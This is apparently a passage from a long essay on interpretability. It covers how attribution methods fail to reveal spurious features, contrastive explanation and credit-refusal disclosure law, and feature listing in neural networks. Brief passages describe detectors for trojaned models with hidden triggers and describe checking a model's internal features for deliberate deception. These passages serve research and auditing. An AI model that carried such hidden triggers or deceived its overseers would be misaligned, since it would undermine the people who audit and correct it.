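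The last row weakens even the conclusion about the tag. Heatmaps from normal models, which hardly reacted to the tag, also highlighted it, with scores not far below those in the first row. On the dog photos, the gradient's heatmaps even resembled the ideal more closely for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). So a developer who sees the tag highlighted can't conclude that the model relies on it. Anyone who already suspects the tag would do better to paste it onto some images and see whether the answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to sort their models.

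The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues say that the methods don't reveal an unsuspected tag, but three of the four methods have low scores, which on the paper's scale means that the two models' heatmaps looked rather different. This difference would be little help to a developer who has no second model for comparison. We would also need to know how much the heatmaps of two normal models differ.

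A simpler reason to expect little warning from images without the tag is that they contain no tag to highlight. For Integrated Gradients, Adebayo and colleagues used a baseline that is usually an all-black image. With an all-black baseline, the corner where the tag would go scores 0 if it is black.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) avoids this problem by examining the training data. In its experiment, a red square was added to the corner of training photos of sheep, but not to photos of cows or to the test photos. The model learned to rely on the square, and a heatmap of a test photo could not show this because the square wasn't there. The training photos that most influenced the model's answers were of sheep with red squares. The method requires access to the training data, and a person still has to notice what the influential photos have in common.

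### What people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models. About half of these people had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

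Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and some saw only the model's predictions. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a user-chosen concept, such as floppy ears. In the laboratory tests, TCAV had revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers included them among the concepts. If the researchers tested only ordinary concepts, they could not tell spurious models from normal ones.

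The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The median rating of the spurious model was negative only among people who had both a warning and TCAV scores. For everyone else who saw an explanation, it was 3, the middle of the scale. The heatmaps were of some use, since SmoothGrad users rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one even without a warning. But a rating of 3 wouldn't keep a faulty model out of a hospital, and warning these users about spurious signals didn't lower it.

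### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information about unsuspected features than these results suggest. They first question the measures. In their toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, and perfect heatmaps scored 1. The measure barely separates the two, so it is a poor guide to a real heatmap's quality.

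They replaced the human viewer with a second network that predicts from a heatmap whether it came from a spurious model. For each type of mark, they trained 100 spurious models, which relied on the mark, and 100 models that didn't. They trained the second network on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 60. The score is the second network's accuracy, and random guessing would give 0.5.

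The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from two standard collections, and the marks were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 on the first collection and 0.99 to 1.00 on the second, where it stayed above 0.98 even for images that had no mark and didn't belong to the marked class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would give a person a clue.

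Such heatmaps can therefore contain traces of an unsuspected feature. Training on marked data evidently changes how a network treats other images too. But the second network learned from 140 models that somebody had already sorted, and all the spurious ones relied on the mark it would later be tested on. A developer with one model and no idea what is wrong with it has no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues call for new techniques that would make the hidden information usable.

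Automatic detectors have had some success on models that someone has tampered with. Such a model behaves normally until a trigger appears in the input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes detectors from Boston University that look for unusual patterns in gradients and Integrated Gradients without knowing the trigger. In one round of the programme, on models that detect malicious PDF files, they separated tampered models from clean ones with a score of up to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The approach has limitations, according to the report.

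### Marked birds and planted words

The results of Adebayo and colleagues broadly agree with what Zhou and colleagues had found on photos of birds. Zhou's team took pairs of easily confused species, randomised the labels, and marked the images that had one of the two labels by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, which they could have achieved only by using the mark. Nearly all of the attribution should therefore have fallen on the part of the image that the mark changed. SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69% of its attribution there, but a random heatmap would have placed 40% there, the share of the image that this part covered.

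The methods also tended to miss when a model used the absence of a mark. If images with one label have a watermark and images with the other don't, an empty corner is as informative as a watermark. Heatmaps highlighted the watermark more reliably than the empty corner, so they could mislead people about why the model chose the label without a watermark.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models on data where the bird species still partly predicted the label. Suppose r = 0.8, so that the species alone gives the right label at most 80% of the time, while the mark always does. Accuracy is 50% with no information. Adding the mark raises it by 50 points if the mark is added first, and by at least 20 if it is added after the species. Averaged over the two orders, the mark contributes at least 35 of the 50 points, so it should get at least 70% of the credit. This minimum falls as r rises. SHAP is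 meant to estimate Shapley values, but it followed the expected pattern only for watermarks and not for the other marks.

For text, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented words to film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest case, one word revealed the label, while the harder cases required two words together or two words in a certain order. On texts with planted words, models trained on the altered data were right at least 99.7% of the time, and models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. Sarpong and Commey value this protocol because it establishes what the model relies on, which can't be learned by asking people to mark the important words.

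The best method depended on the model. For BERT, a widely used language model, the gradient method had a precision (the share of top-ranked words that were planted) of 0.99 or more in seven of nine tests. For the LSTM, an older type of network, the same method had a precision of only about 0.5 in most tests. It often ranked one of the two planted words first and the other far down. On the Wikipedia comments where the label depended on two words together, a reader would have had to go through 26 words of the ranking on average to find both.

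Small technical choices mattered as much. A language model represents each word as a row of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a row of numbers, which the software must reduce to one score. Using the row's length as a vector gave the excellent results for BERT, while averaging the numbers gave a precision of 0.34 to 0.46. With Integrated Gradients, changing the baseline from zeros to BERT's mask symbol raised the precision on one set of short reviews from 0.29 to 0.71. The figures come from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

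Some researchers read a model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to a later step of the calculation, as if they were attribution scores. Zhou and colleagues labeled beer reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a". The model predicted the labels correctly over 97% of the time, so it must have been using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

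### Highlights that come from the image or the method

False alarms also occur with features other than the hospital tag. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already reported that some attribution methods are more likely than others to credit features that don't matter to the model. One explanation is that heatmaps partly reproduce whatever is conspicuous in the picture.

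An edge detector is a good baseline for attribution methods because it draws the outlines in an image without using any model. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a test on 100 images with planted patches that trigger a wrong answer. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect, consistently located the patches better than the edge detector. LIME and a version of the Shapley value were slightly better than the edge detector on average.

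*Feature salience* (2026) compares networks trained on cat and dog photos with watermarks on only one class, on both classes equally, or on neither. It tests five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, against an edge filter and the raw image. It concludes that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than on how well it predicts the class. If so, attribution methods will tend to highlight a bright watermark whether or not it is useful to the model.

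With text, we can look for bias of this kind by training a model on data that has no pattern to learn. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 symbols with random labels. Both models performed at chance, as expected. If the explanations were unbiased, each of the 20 positions would rank as most important about equally often.

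Kamp and colleagues measured how far the top-ranked positions in sequences of full stops and commas departed from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 and 0.16. Both methods were applied to the same models, so the models alone can't account for the difference.

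The choice of model also affected the explanations. With a different set of symbols, BERT's explanations depended more on position than on which symbol appeared there (0.30 against 0.06 on average), while ModernBERT's depended more on the symbol than on its position (0.29 against 0.19). The random starting point for training also changed the pattern. Some of this may come from the models' real dependence on position or symbol rather than from the attribution methods, since a network trained on random labels can still react more to one position than another.

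Kamp and colleagues found similar preferences in models that had learned a real task. The models recognised statements about cause and effect almost perfectly. Kamp and colleagues joined three such statements in every possible order, so no position should have had an advantage, but BERT's explanations still slightly favoured the last statement. On the random data, the usual deletion tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, did not reveal the bias. Their scores were close to zero for every method, including the most biased.

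These preferences are accidental, but Adebayo and colleagues also cite several studies in which researchers made attributions misleading on purpose.

BERT and ModernBERT are small by current standards. In some experiments on larger language models, researchers instead plant a hint in the prompt and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasons.

### Features that nobody planted

Most planted features are easy to find because they sit in one place, people can see them, and researchers make sure the model relies on them heavily. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) calls tests of this kind a basic sanity check. It reports that in an earlier benchmark of several interpretability tools, people picked the planted trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But people could use the options to work out what to look for, and a developer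 who doesn't suspect a problem wouldn't have such a list.

Features that models pick up by accident can be much less distinct than planted ones. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) mentions rulers and hair in photos of skin, but also shifts in colour. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) discusses signs of a patient's sex, age or race that may extend across a whole medical image and be invisible to people. An accurate heatmap of such a feature might be a faint tint over the whole image. The planted feature most like these is the blur, which the heatmaps failed to show.

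Researchers have started to look for natural features without specifying them in advance. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reviews methods that compare explanations across many images to find unusual ones. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung also has a drain, the usual treatment, so a network can learn to detect the drain. The procedure takes the 120 internal features that best separate the two groups of patients and has a language model rate how spurious each one is, without information on who has a drain. It can only catch features that the language model identifies as irrelevant to the disease.

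Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model, in which developers train a model that must use a known feature and check that their explanations reveal it. The lender could do this by training a copy of its model on data in which the form version determines every loan decision. If the form version didn't appear at the top of the chart, the lender would know not to trust the chart. If it did, the lender still wouldn't know whether the chart could reveal a proxy made up of several inputs, like the combination of age, sex and capital losses that stood in for marital status in the census data.

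## What a full list of features leaves unexplained

Suppose an auditor overcomes these difficulties and gets a complete and correct list of the features the lender's model uses: income, savings, guarantor, postcode and fraud flag. The list answers the auditor's question but leaves out most of what anyone would need to know to predict or judge the model's decisions.

### Opposite models with the same list

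A second lender could score everyone at 100 minus the first lender's score and approve any application scoring above 50. The full list of features its model uses would be the same five as the first lender's, but it would make the opposite decision on all 64 possible applications. The first lender approves 14 of them, all from people with a good income and no fraud flag. The second would decline those 14 and approve the other 50, including everyone with a fraud flag.

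Many other models use the same five features. Five yes-or-no features allow 2³², or about 4.29 billion, different rules for approving and declining applications, and only about 325,000 of those rules ignore at least one of the five. An auditor who learns that a model uses all five has ruled out less than 0.01% of the possible rules. Learning that a model ignores a feature is much more informative. With the form version as a sixth yes-or-no input, there are 2⁶⁴ rules, and only about one in 4.3 billion of them ignores the form version. Real models aren't drawn at random from all possible rules, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that most of the information in such a list comes from which features it leaves out.

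The direction of an effect can matter more than its presence. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) describes a model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit. When they analysed its features, they found that it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors had historically treated these patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died, and the model had learned the lower death rate but not that the treatment explained it. A hospital that relied on the model would have put people with asthma at risk. The developers could edit the model to remove the association before anyone used it. A doctor who saw only a list of the model's features would probably have found nothing wrong, since asthma is an obvious factor to consider in a patient with pneumonia.

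The list doesn't show how features combine either, so it is little use as advice. A high earner in a listed postcode with no savings, guarantor or fraud flag scores 40 and is refused a loan. Savings or a guarantor would raise the score to 60, and moving outside the listed postcodes would raise it to 50. Any one of these changes would secure the loan, but none of them would secure one for a low earner.

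### When a model uses nearly everything

If a model uses 298 of the 300 entries on an application form, a list of the features it uses is nearly identical to the form. An applicant learns almost nothing from that list, although an auditor learns something from the two missing entries.

One solution is to train a model that uses less. Sankaran describes sparse logistic regression, which chooses a weight β for each feature by minimising

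prediction error + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_D|)

where D is the number of features. The second term penalises every weight that isn't zero, so the training procedure sets many of them to exactly zero, and a larger λ gives a simpler but less flexible model. Sankaran tries this on simulated data about the gut microbes of 500 people, with 144 species measured at 50 points in time, or 7,200 inputs per person. The sparse model told healthy people from sick ones with 78% accuracy on new cases. A short list of the features in such a model can be complete, whereas a short list of the top features in a dense model omits features that do have an effect.

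Lenders with a dense model have to shorten the explanation instead. Mittelstadt notes in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that explaining a single output doesn't strictly require every feature, weight and dependency, and that pointing to one critically influential value can be enough. To give that shorter explanation, someone has to choose which value to point to.

### Why this rather than that

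Philosophers have studied how people choose a few causes out of many. David Lewis held in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is too long to tell in full, so explanations are partial, and what is worth including depends on what the listener wants to know. Often the listener wants to know why one thing happened rather than another. Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about interpretability) proposed a rule for such questions in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). Roughly, we should name a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it didn't. Germund Hesslow had similarly argued in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) that the causes we select depend on what we compare the event with.

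Why the lender refused the high earner with a score of 40 depends on whom we compare them with. A colleague who earns as much, also has no savings or guarantor, and lives across town scored 50. The lender refused the high earner rather than this colleague because of the postcode, the only difference between them. A neighbour with the same income scored 60, and the lender refused the high earner rather than this neighbour because the neighbour has savings. Both explanations are true, but each is correct for only one comparison. The full list of five features contains both and doesn't indicate which one fits.

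The rule doesn't always pick out a single cause. Suppose the applicant asks about someone with the same income who has savings, lives outside the listed postcodes and scored 70. Either difference alone would have been enough to get this applicant the loan, so we need some further reason to mention one and not the other.

Tim Miller's 2017 survey of philosophy and psychology, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, found that people's explanations tend to be contrastive and selective, and that people often favour unusual causes over normal ones. This helps explain why nobody says they got a loan because no fraud warning came up. Most applicants have no warning, so its absence seems normal. But if the lender explained a thousand approvals this way, an auditor might never see the fraud flag mentioned, even though a different value would have reversed every approval.

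These theories make a good case for giving the applicant a short answer, but they don't justify every short answer a lender might give. In a conversation, the person asking the question chooses the comparison and can ask again if the answer misses the point. In a refusal letter, the lender chooses the comparison, and may prefer to mention savings rather than postcode. Mittelstadt lists the exploitation of people's trust through deceptive explanations among the risks of making AI systems more open, and a lender could mislead applicants in this way without writing anything false.

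### One large effect and a hundred small ones

A different model might add 40 points to a score for one feature and 0.6 points for each of a hundred others, so someone with all of them would score 100. Compared with a baseline of zeros, the first feature is by far the largest single influence, adding about 67 times as much as any other, but it accounts for only 40 of the 100 points. A list of the top four features would account for 41.8 points, and a list would need 85 features to account for 90.

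How much a short list loses by omitting the other features depends partly on how they vary together. Suppose half of all applicants have each feature, independently of the rest. The hundred small effects then largely average out, adding 30 points for the typical applicant and between about 24 and 36 for 95% of applicants. The main feature still makes a 40-point difference and accounts for about 98% of the variance in scores. Someone who wants to know why two randomly chosen applicants got different scores would lose very little by ignoring the other hundred features.

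Now suppose the cut-off is 70, everyone has the main feature, and each small feature is present for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, independently within each group. An applicant needs at least 50 of the hundred small features to reach 70 points, so about 98% of group A will get the loan, compared with about 3% of group B. The main feature would rank first for every applicant but contributes nothing to this gap, which comes from small features that each move a score by at most 0.6 points.

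A list of all 101 features wouldn't reveal the gap either, because it doesn't show how much each feature adds or how common it is in each group. Finding the gap requires comparing outcomes between groups, which is a third kind of evidence alongside the two accounts.

Small effects also matter near the cut-off. An applicant with the main feature and 49 of the others scores 69.4, and any one of the 51 missing features would have changed the decision. A useful explanation would include this fact. A line such as "100 other factors: 29.4 points out of a possible 60" would also show the reader how much the short list omits. Any attribution method that satisfies the sum rule gives the number of points for this line.

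### What American lenders have to disclose

American law gives people several rights to information about credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal. Regulation B sets out the details, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the notices that give applicants these reasons are meant to make lending more transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination.

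The CFPB's commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. It sets no fixed number, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must include a principal reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

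The notice therefore shows which factors influenced the decision, but not by how much. It covers only factors that counted against the applicant, and only when the lender turns someone down or takes some other adverse action. A high earner who gets the loan despite losing 10 points for a listed postcode receives no reasons, because the lender can give notice of an approval by handing over the money.

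The CFPB accepts various methods for choosing the reasons from a scoring system, and describes two. Both find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, but one uses the average for applicants who only just passed and the other uses the average for all applicants. Here is an invented example with a pass mark of 50.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
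|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| Savings | 5 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 4 |

One method ranks savings first and the other ranks income first. On a scorecard like this, where each factor has its own points, the two methods give Shapley values (with marginal averages) for two different baselines. They also answer different contrastive questions. One is why the lender refused this person rather than someone who barely qualified, and the other is why it refused this person rather than a typical applicant. To use either method with the first loan model, the lender would need a rule for dividing the points, because the postcode has no points of its own until we know the applicant's income.

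The problem is worse with the long-tail model. The applicant who scores 69.4 lacks 51 features worth 0.6 points each. If the lender measures the shortfall from a full score, all 51 tie, and there are 249,900 ways to choose four of them. Any four would be true reasons, but together they would account for only 2.4 of the 30.6 missing points. The rule against omitting a principal reason doesn't help much when all the reasons are equally important, and a lender could easily choose the four least embarrassing ones.

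The Fair Credit Reporting Act deals mainly with the agencies that keep records of people's borrowing. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* requires an agency to show people all the information in their file on request, along with most of its sources and the names of those who obtained reports on them. This right doesn't cover credit scores or other risk predictors, but people can request a credit score separately, with the range of possible scores and the "key factors" that lowered it. The statute defines key factors as all the relevant reasons, in order of their effect on the score, but limits them to four, although the number of recent enquiries can be a fifth. The U.S. Code also requires a lender that turns someone down based on a credit report to send them any credit score it used, with the key factors.

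The key factors explain the score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision. The CFPB therefore says that disclosing them doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. Even a complete file doesn't show what the lender's model uses. It may contain records that no model uses, and the lender may rely on information from the application form that the agency has never seen.

### What European courts expect

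The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score. The information she received had even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

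CK had received some information about what went into the score, and even a statement about weights, but she had no way to connect either to the refusal.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should disclose much more, including the personal data it had processed, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information. Disclosing all of this would have come close to giving her the model.

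The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Handing over only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet this standard. The explanation must allow people to understand which of their personal data the company used in the decision, and the company must give one even if the system is complex. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

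This standard combines parts of both accounts. "Which data were used" is a question about use, while "what change would have altered the result" is closer to influence. But the judgment doesn't define "used", which, as we saw, has at least five senses. The original loan applicant's guarantor made the savings redundant, so a company could argue either way about whether it had used them. The Court also asks only about the data of the person concerned, not about every possible applicant.

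Companies often object that their models are trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company must then give the information it considers protected to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the individual may see. Austria could not automatically exclude access when a trade secret was involved. The authority or court could therefore still receive and check a formula that would be useless to CK as an explanation.

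The disclosures in the two systems allow people to check different things.

| Disclosure | What the person can check | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a refusal (US) | Whether the named facts are correct, and whether a named reason is unlawful | Other features the model uses, and the size of each effect |
| Key factors for a credit score (US) | What lowered the score most | Why the lender refused the loan |
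| Consumer's file (US) | Whether the agency's records are correct, and who obtained them | Which records a model used |
| Explanation of an automated decision (EU) | Which of their data the company used, and possibly what change would have altered the result | Whether the explanation matches the model |
| Copy of personal data (EU) | Whether the data are correct | How the data affected the decision |

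People can dispute a wrong fact in their file or correct their personal data without understanding the model. The right to do so may be the most useful of these rights in practice, because an error in the data can lead to a refusal even if the model is sound.

### American guidance in 2026

The CFPB used to have two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the checklist of reasons on the agency's sample forms, and stated that choosing from the list is enough only if the reasons are specific and are the principal ones. Earnest, the student-loan company, had fallen short in much the same way when its employees chose reasons from an incomplete drop-down menu.

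The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with an advisory opinion on the disclosure of consumers' files, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which covers dozens of documents, the agency explained that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It also said that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it didn't consider people's reliance on non-binding guidance a reason to keep that guidance. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

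Lenders have lost the CFPB's explanation of how the rule applies to AI, but the duty remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B rather than from the circulars. The commentary as it stood in August 2026 still required lenders to disclose the actual principal reasons and made no exception for models that are hard to interpret.

The rules on unequal outcomes changed more. In April 2026 the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B, effective 21 July, that remove all references to disparate impact, the principle that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not agree with the agency's interpretation. Two days after the amendments took effect, the CFPB also removed disparate impact from its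 instructions to examiners, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*, although examiners will still review the risks of lenders' models. A disparate-impact claim could challenge a result like the gap between groups A and B, but a refusal notice can't reveal that gap, however accurate its four reasons are.

Burlingham reports in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* that the federal banking agencies have also issued more flexible guidance on managing model risk. Some states are moving in the other direction. Colorado, for example, has adopted AI rules whose definition of financial services includes loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

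PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that the rent and employment records lenders use can act as proxies in unfair lending. It adds that a borrower turned down over a rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. In either case, even if "rental history" is the true reason for the refusal, the borrower can't tell from those words whether it stood in for race.

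## Listing the features inside a neural network

A loan form has a few hundred entries at most, but a language model accepts any text, so a list of every word that can change its output would be little more than a dictionary. To learn something useful about such a model, researchers study what it computes between the words and the answer. Its artificial neurons produce numbers called activations, and patterns in those numbers represent properties of the text, for example that it concerns Texas. These properties are the model's internal features.

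Safety researchers would like an account of which internal features a model uses, because a dangerous behaviour may depend on one that is inactive on ordinary inputs. A model could answer millions of prompts well and still contain a feature that responds to some rare circumstance and changes what the model does. Tests on ordinary prompts would probably miss it, just as a sample of applications can miss a fraud flag that only 1% of them carry. An account of what influenced the answers to those prompts would miss it too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, want to be confident that a model will never do things such as deliberately deceive people. They think a list of all the model's internal features would be a powerful tool for this, because somebody could check every feature, including those that no test had activated.

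### What a network contains and what it uses

A list of a network's features could wrongly include information that the network contains but doesn't use. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that property. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

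Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a small network. The network computes the correct score, F, and passes it through two neurons that also encode the form version, V. One neuron's value is F + V, the other's is F − V, and the output is half their sum. For the original applicant, F is 60 and V is 1, so the neurons are at 61 and 59 and the output is 60. A probe can recover the form version perfectly by halving the difference between the neurons. Both neurons respond to the form version and affect the output, but the form version has no effect on the output because it cancels out in the sum.

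A careless ablation can wrongly suggest that the network's output depends on the form version. If we set the first neuron to 0, the output becomes 29.5 for this applicant and 30 for an identical applicant who used the older form, but the ablation itself causes this difference. A better test removes only the information about the form version, by setting both neurons to their average of 60, and this leaves the output unchanged.

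Experiments on image generators show why the test matters. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], a network that turns noise into a picture in four steps and receives the whole prompt, including the word "cat", at every step. Suppressing a group of internal features for the cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, but doing so during the last two steps never removed it. By then, the cat's presence in the picture no longer depended on those features.

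Ablation can also miss features that matter. The same network has an internal feature that is active on the word "dog" and appears to inhibit the cat features. Reversing this feature's effect produced no cats in 36 pictures generated from prompts about dogs. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures but produced only one cat. When Mazur and colleagues did both, the dog became a cat in 36.1% of pictures, even though they suppressed the dog features less strongly. Testing each change separately would have given almost no evidence that the first feature helps keep cats out, just as separate tests of the applicant's savings and guarantor showed no effect.

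### More features than neurons

In language models, neurons that represent a single internal feature seem to be rare, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This means we can't list a model's features by going through its neurons. The main explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons because features share neurons.

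Sharing is possible because most features are absent most of the time. Suppose a network has to store two features, x₁ and x₂, in a single number, h. It can store them as h = x₁ − x₂ and read them back as

x₁ = ReLU(h) and x₂ = ReLU(−h)

where ReLU again turns negative numbers into 0. If only x₁ is present, with a strength of 1, then h is 1 and the network recovers both values exactly. If both are present at full strength, h is 0 and both are lost. When each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, so the network does well on average but fails completely in those rare cases.

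Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into five numbers and then rebuild them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the five most important ones and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above. Other small networks learned to calculate with features stored this way. The researchers knew what the features were because they had made the data. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

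In a real network, researchers have to recover the features from the activations, commonly with a sparse autoencoder. This second network converts the activations at one point in the model into a much longer row of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that row. Its training penalises non-zero entries and errors in the rebuilt activations. Each position in the row is a candidate internal feature, which people label by reading texts that activate it, and the whole set is called a dictionary. A transcoder is similar, but it imitates a layer by predicting the layer's output from its input.

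### The argument for listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues present the listing of all features as a step towards claims about safety. Written out as an argument, the proposal needs four premises:

- The model's computation runs through internal features that somebody could list.
- Some method finds all of them.
- People can label each of them correctly.
- Checking the labelled list shows whether the model is safe.

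There is good evidence that some computations run through features that can be listed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". When they suppressed a group of internal features for Texas and activated the features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently identified the state as a step in finding the capital.

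But a model can also follow a rule that it doesn't represent anywhere. The loan model never approves a low earner, yet no term in its formula stands for "reject low earners". A chess program may choose a move because of thousands of positions it examined, without storing any reason for the choice. A harmful tendency could come from many small habits, with no feature for the tendency itself. The list of features would still include the parts that produce the tendency, just as a list of the loan formula's terms would include the parts that produce its rule. But the list wouldn't show what those parts do together, so the auditor would have to work that out.

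The claim that a method finds every feature is easier to test, and at present it is false. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. It rebuilt the outputs of the model's layers with a normalised error of 21.7%. A dictionary of 10 million features for a smaller 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%. Larger dictionaries did better, but with diminishing gains in how much of the computation their features could explain.

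Rare features are the most likely to be missing. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people as little known as some of the paper's authors, who are presumably mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens (words or parts of words). If a dictionary had no feature for one of these people and failed completely on every token about them, its average error would rise by less than 0.0001 percentage points, so adding the feature during training would bring almost no benefit.

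When researchers don't find a feature, it can also be hard to tell whether the dictionary or the model lacks it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. They found features for these planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, either the dictionary had no feature for the word or the model hadn't planned ahead.

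It isn't clear what a complete list would contain. If a network represents ten makes of car and twelve colours separately, it has 22 features, but a large dictionary could instead have 120 entries such as "red Volvo". Ameisen and colleagues saw something like this when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no internal feature that was active on all twelve. The features also seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every text it was trained on, which would reproduce the network's activity on those texts without explaining it.

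One way around these problems is to build a network without superposition, so that listing its neurons lists its features. Elhage and colleagues say this is easy in their small networks, where a penalty on neuron activity is enough. They also found that superposition appears and disappears abruptly, which suggests that training could remove it entirely. They expect that removing it from a large language model would substantially reduce performance.

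Feature labels can also be wrong. Addition is a good test of them because the possible inputs are few enough to check. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and plotted when each feature was active. From the plots, they saw that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same features from samples of text. For example, they had labelled a feature as being about sums ending in 5 when it was about adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labelling to be much harder for subjects such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can plot every case.

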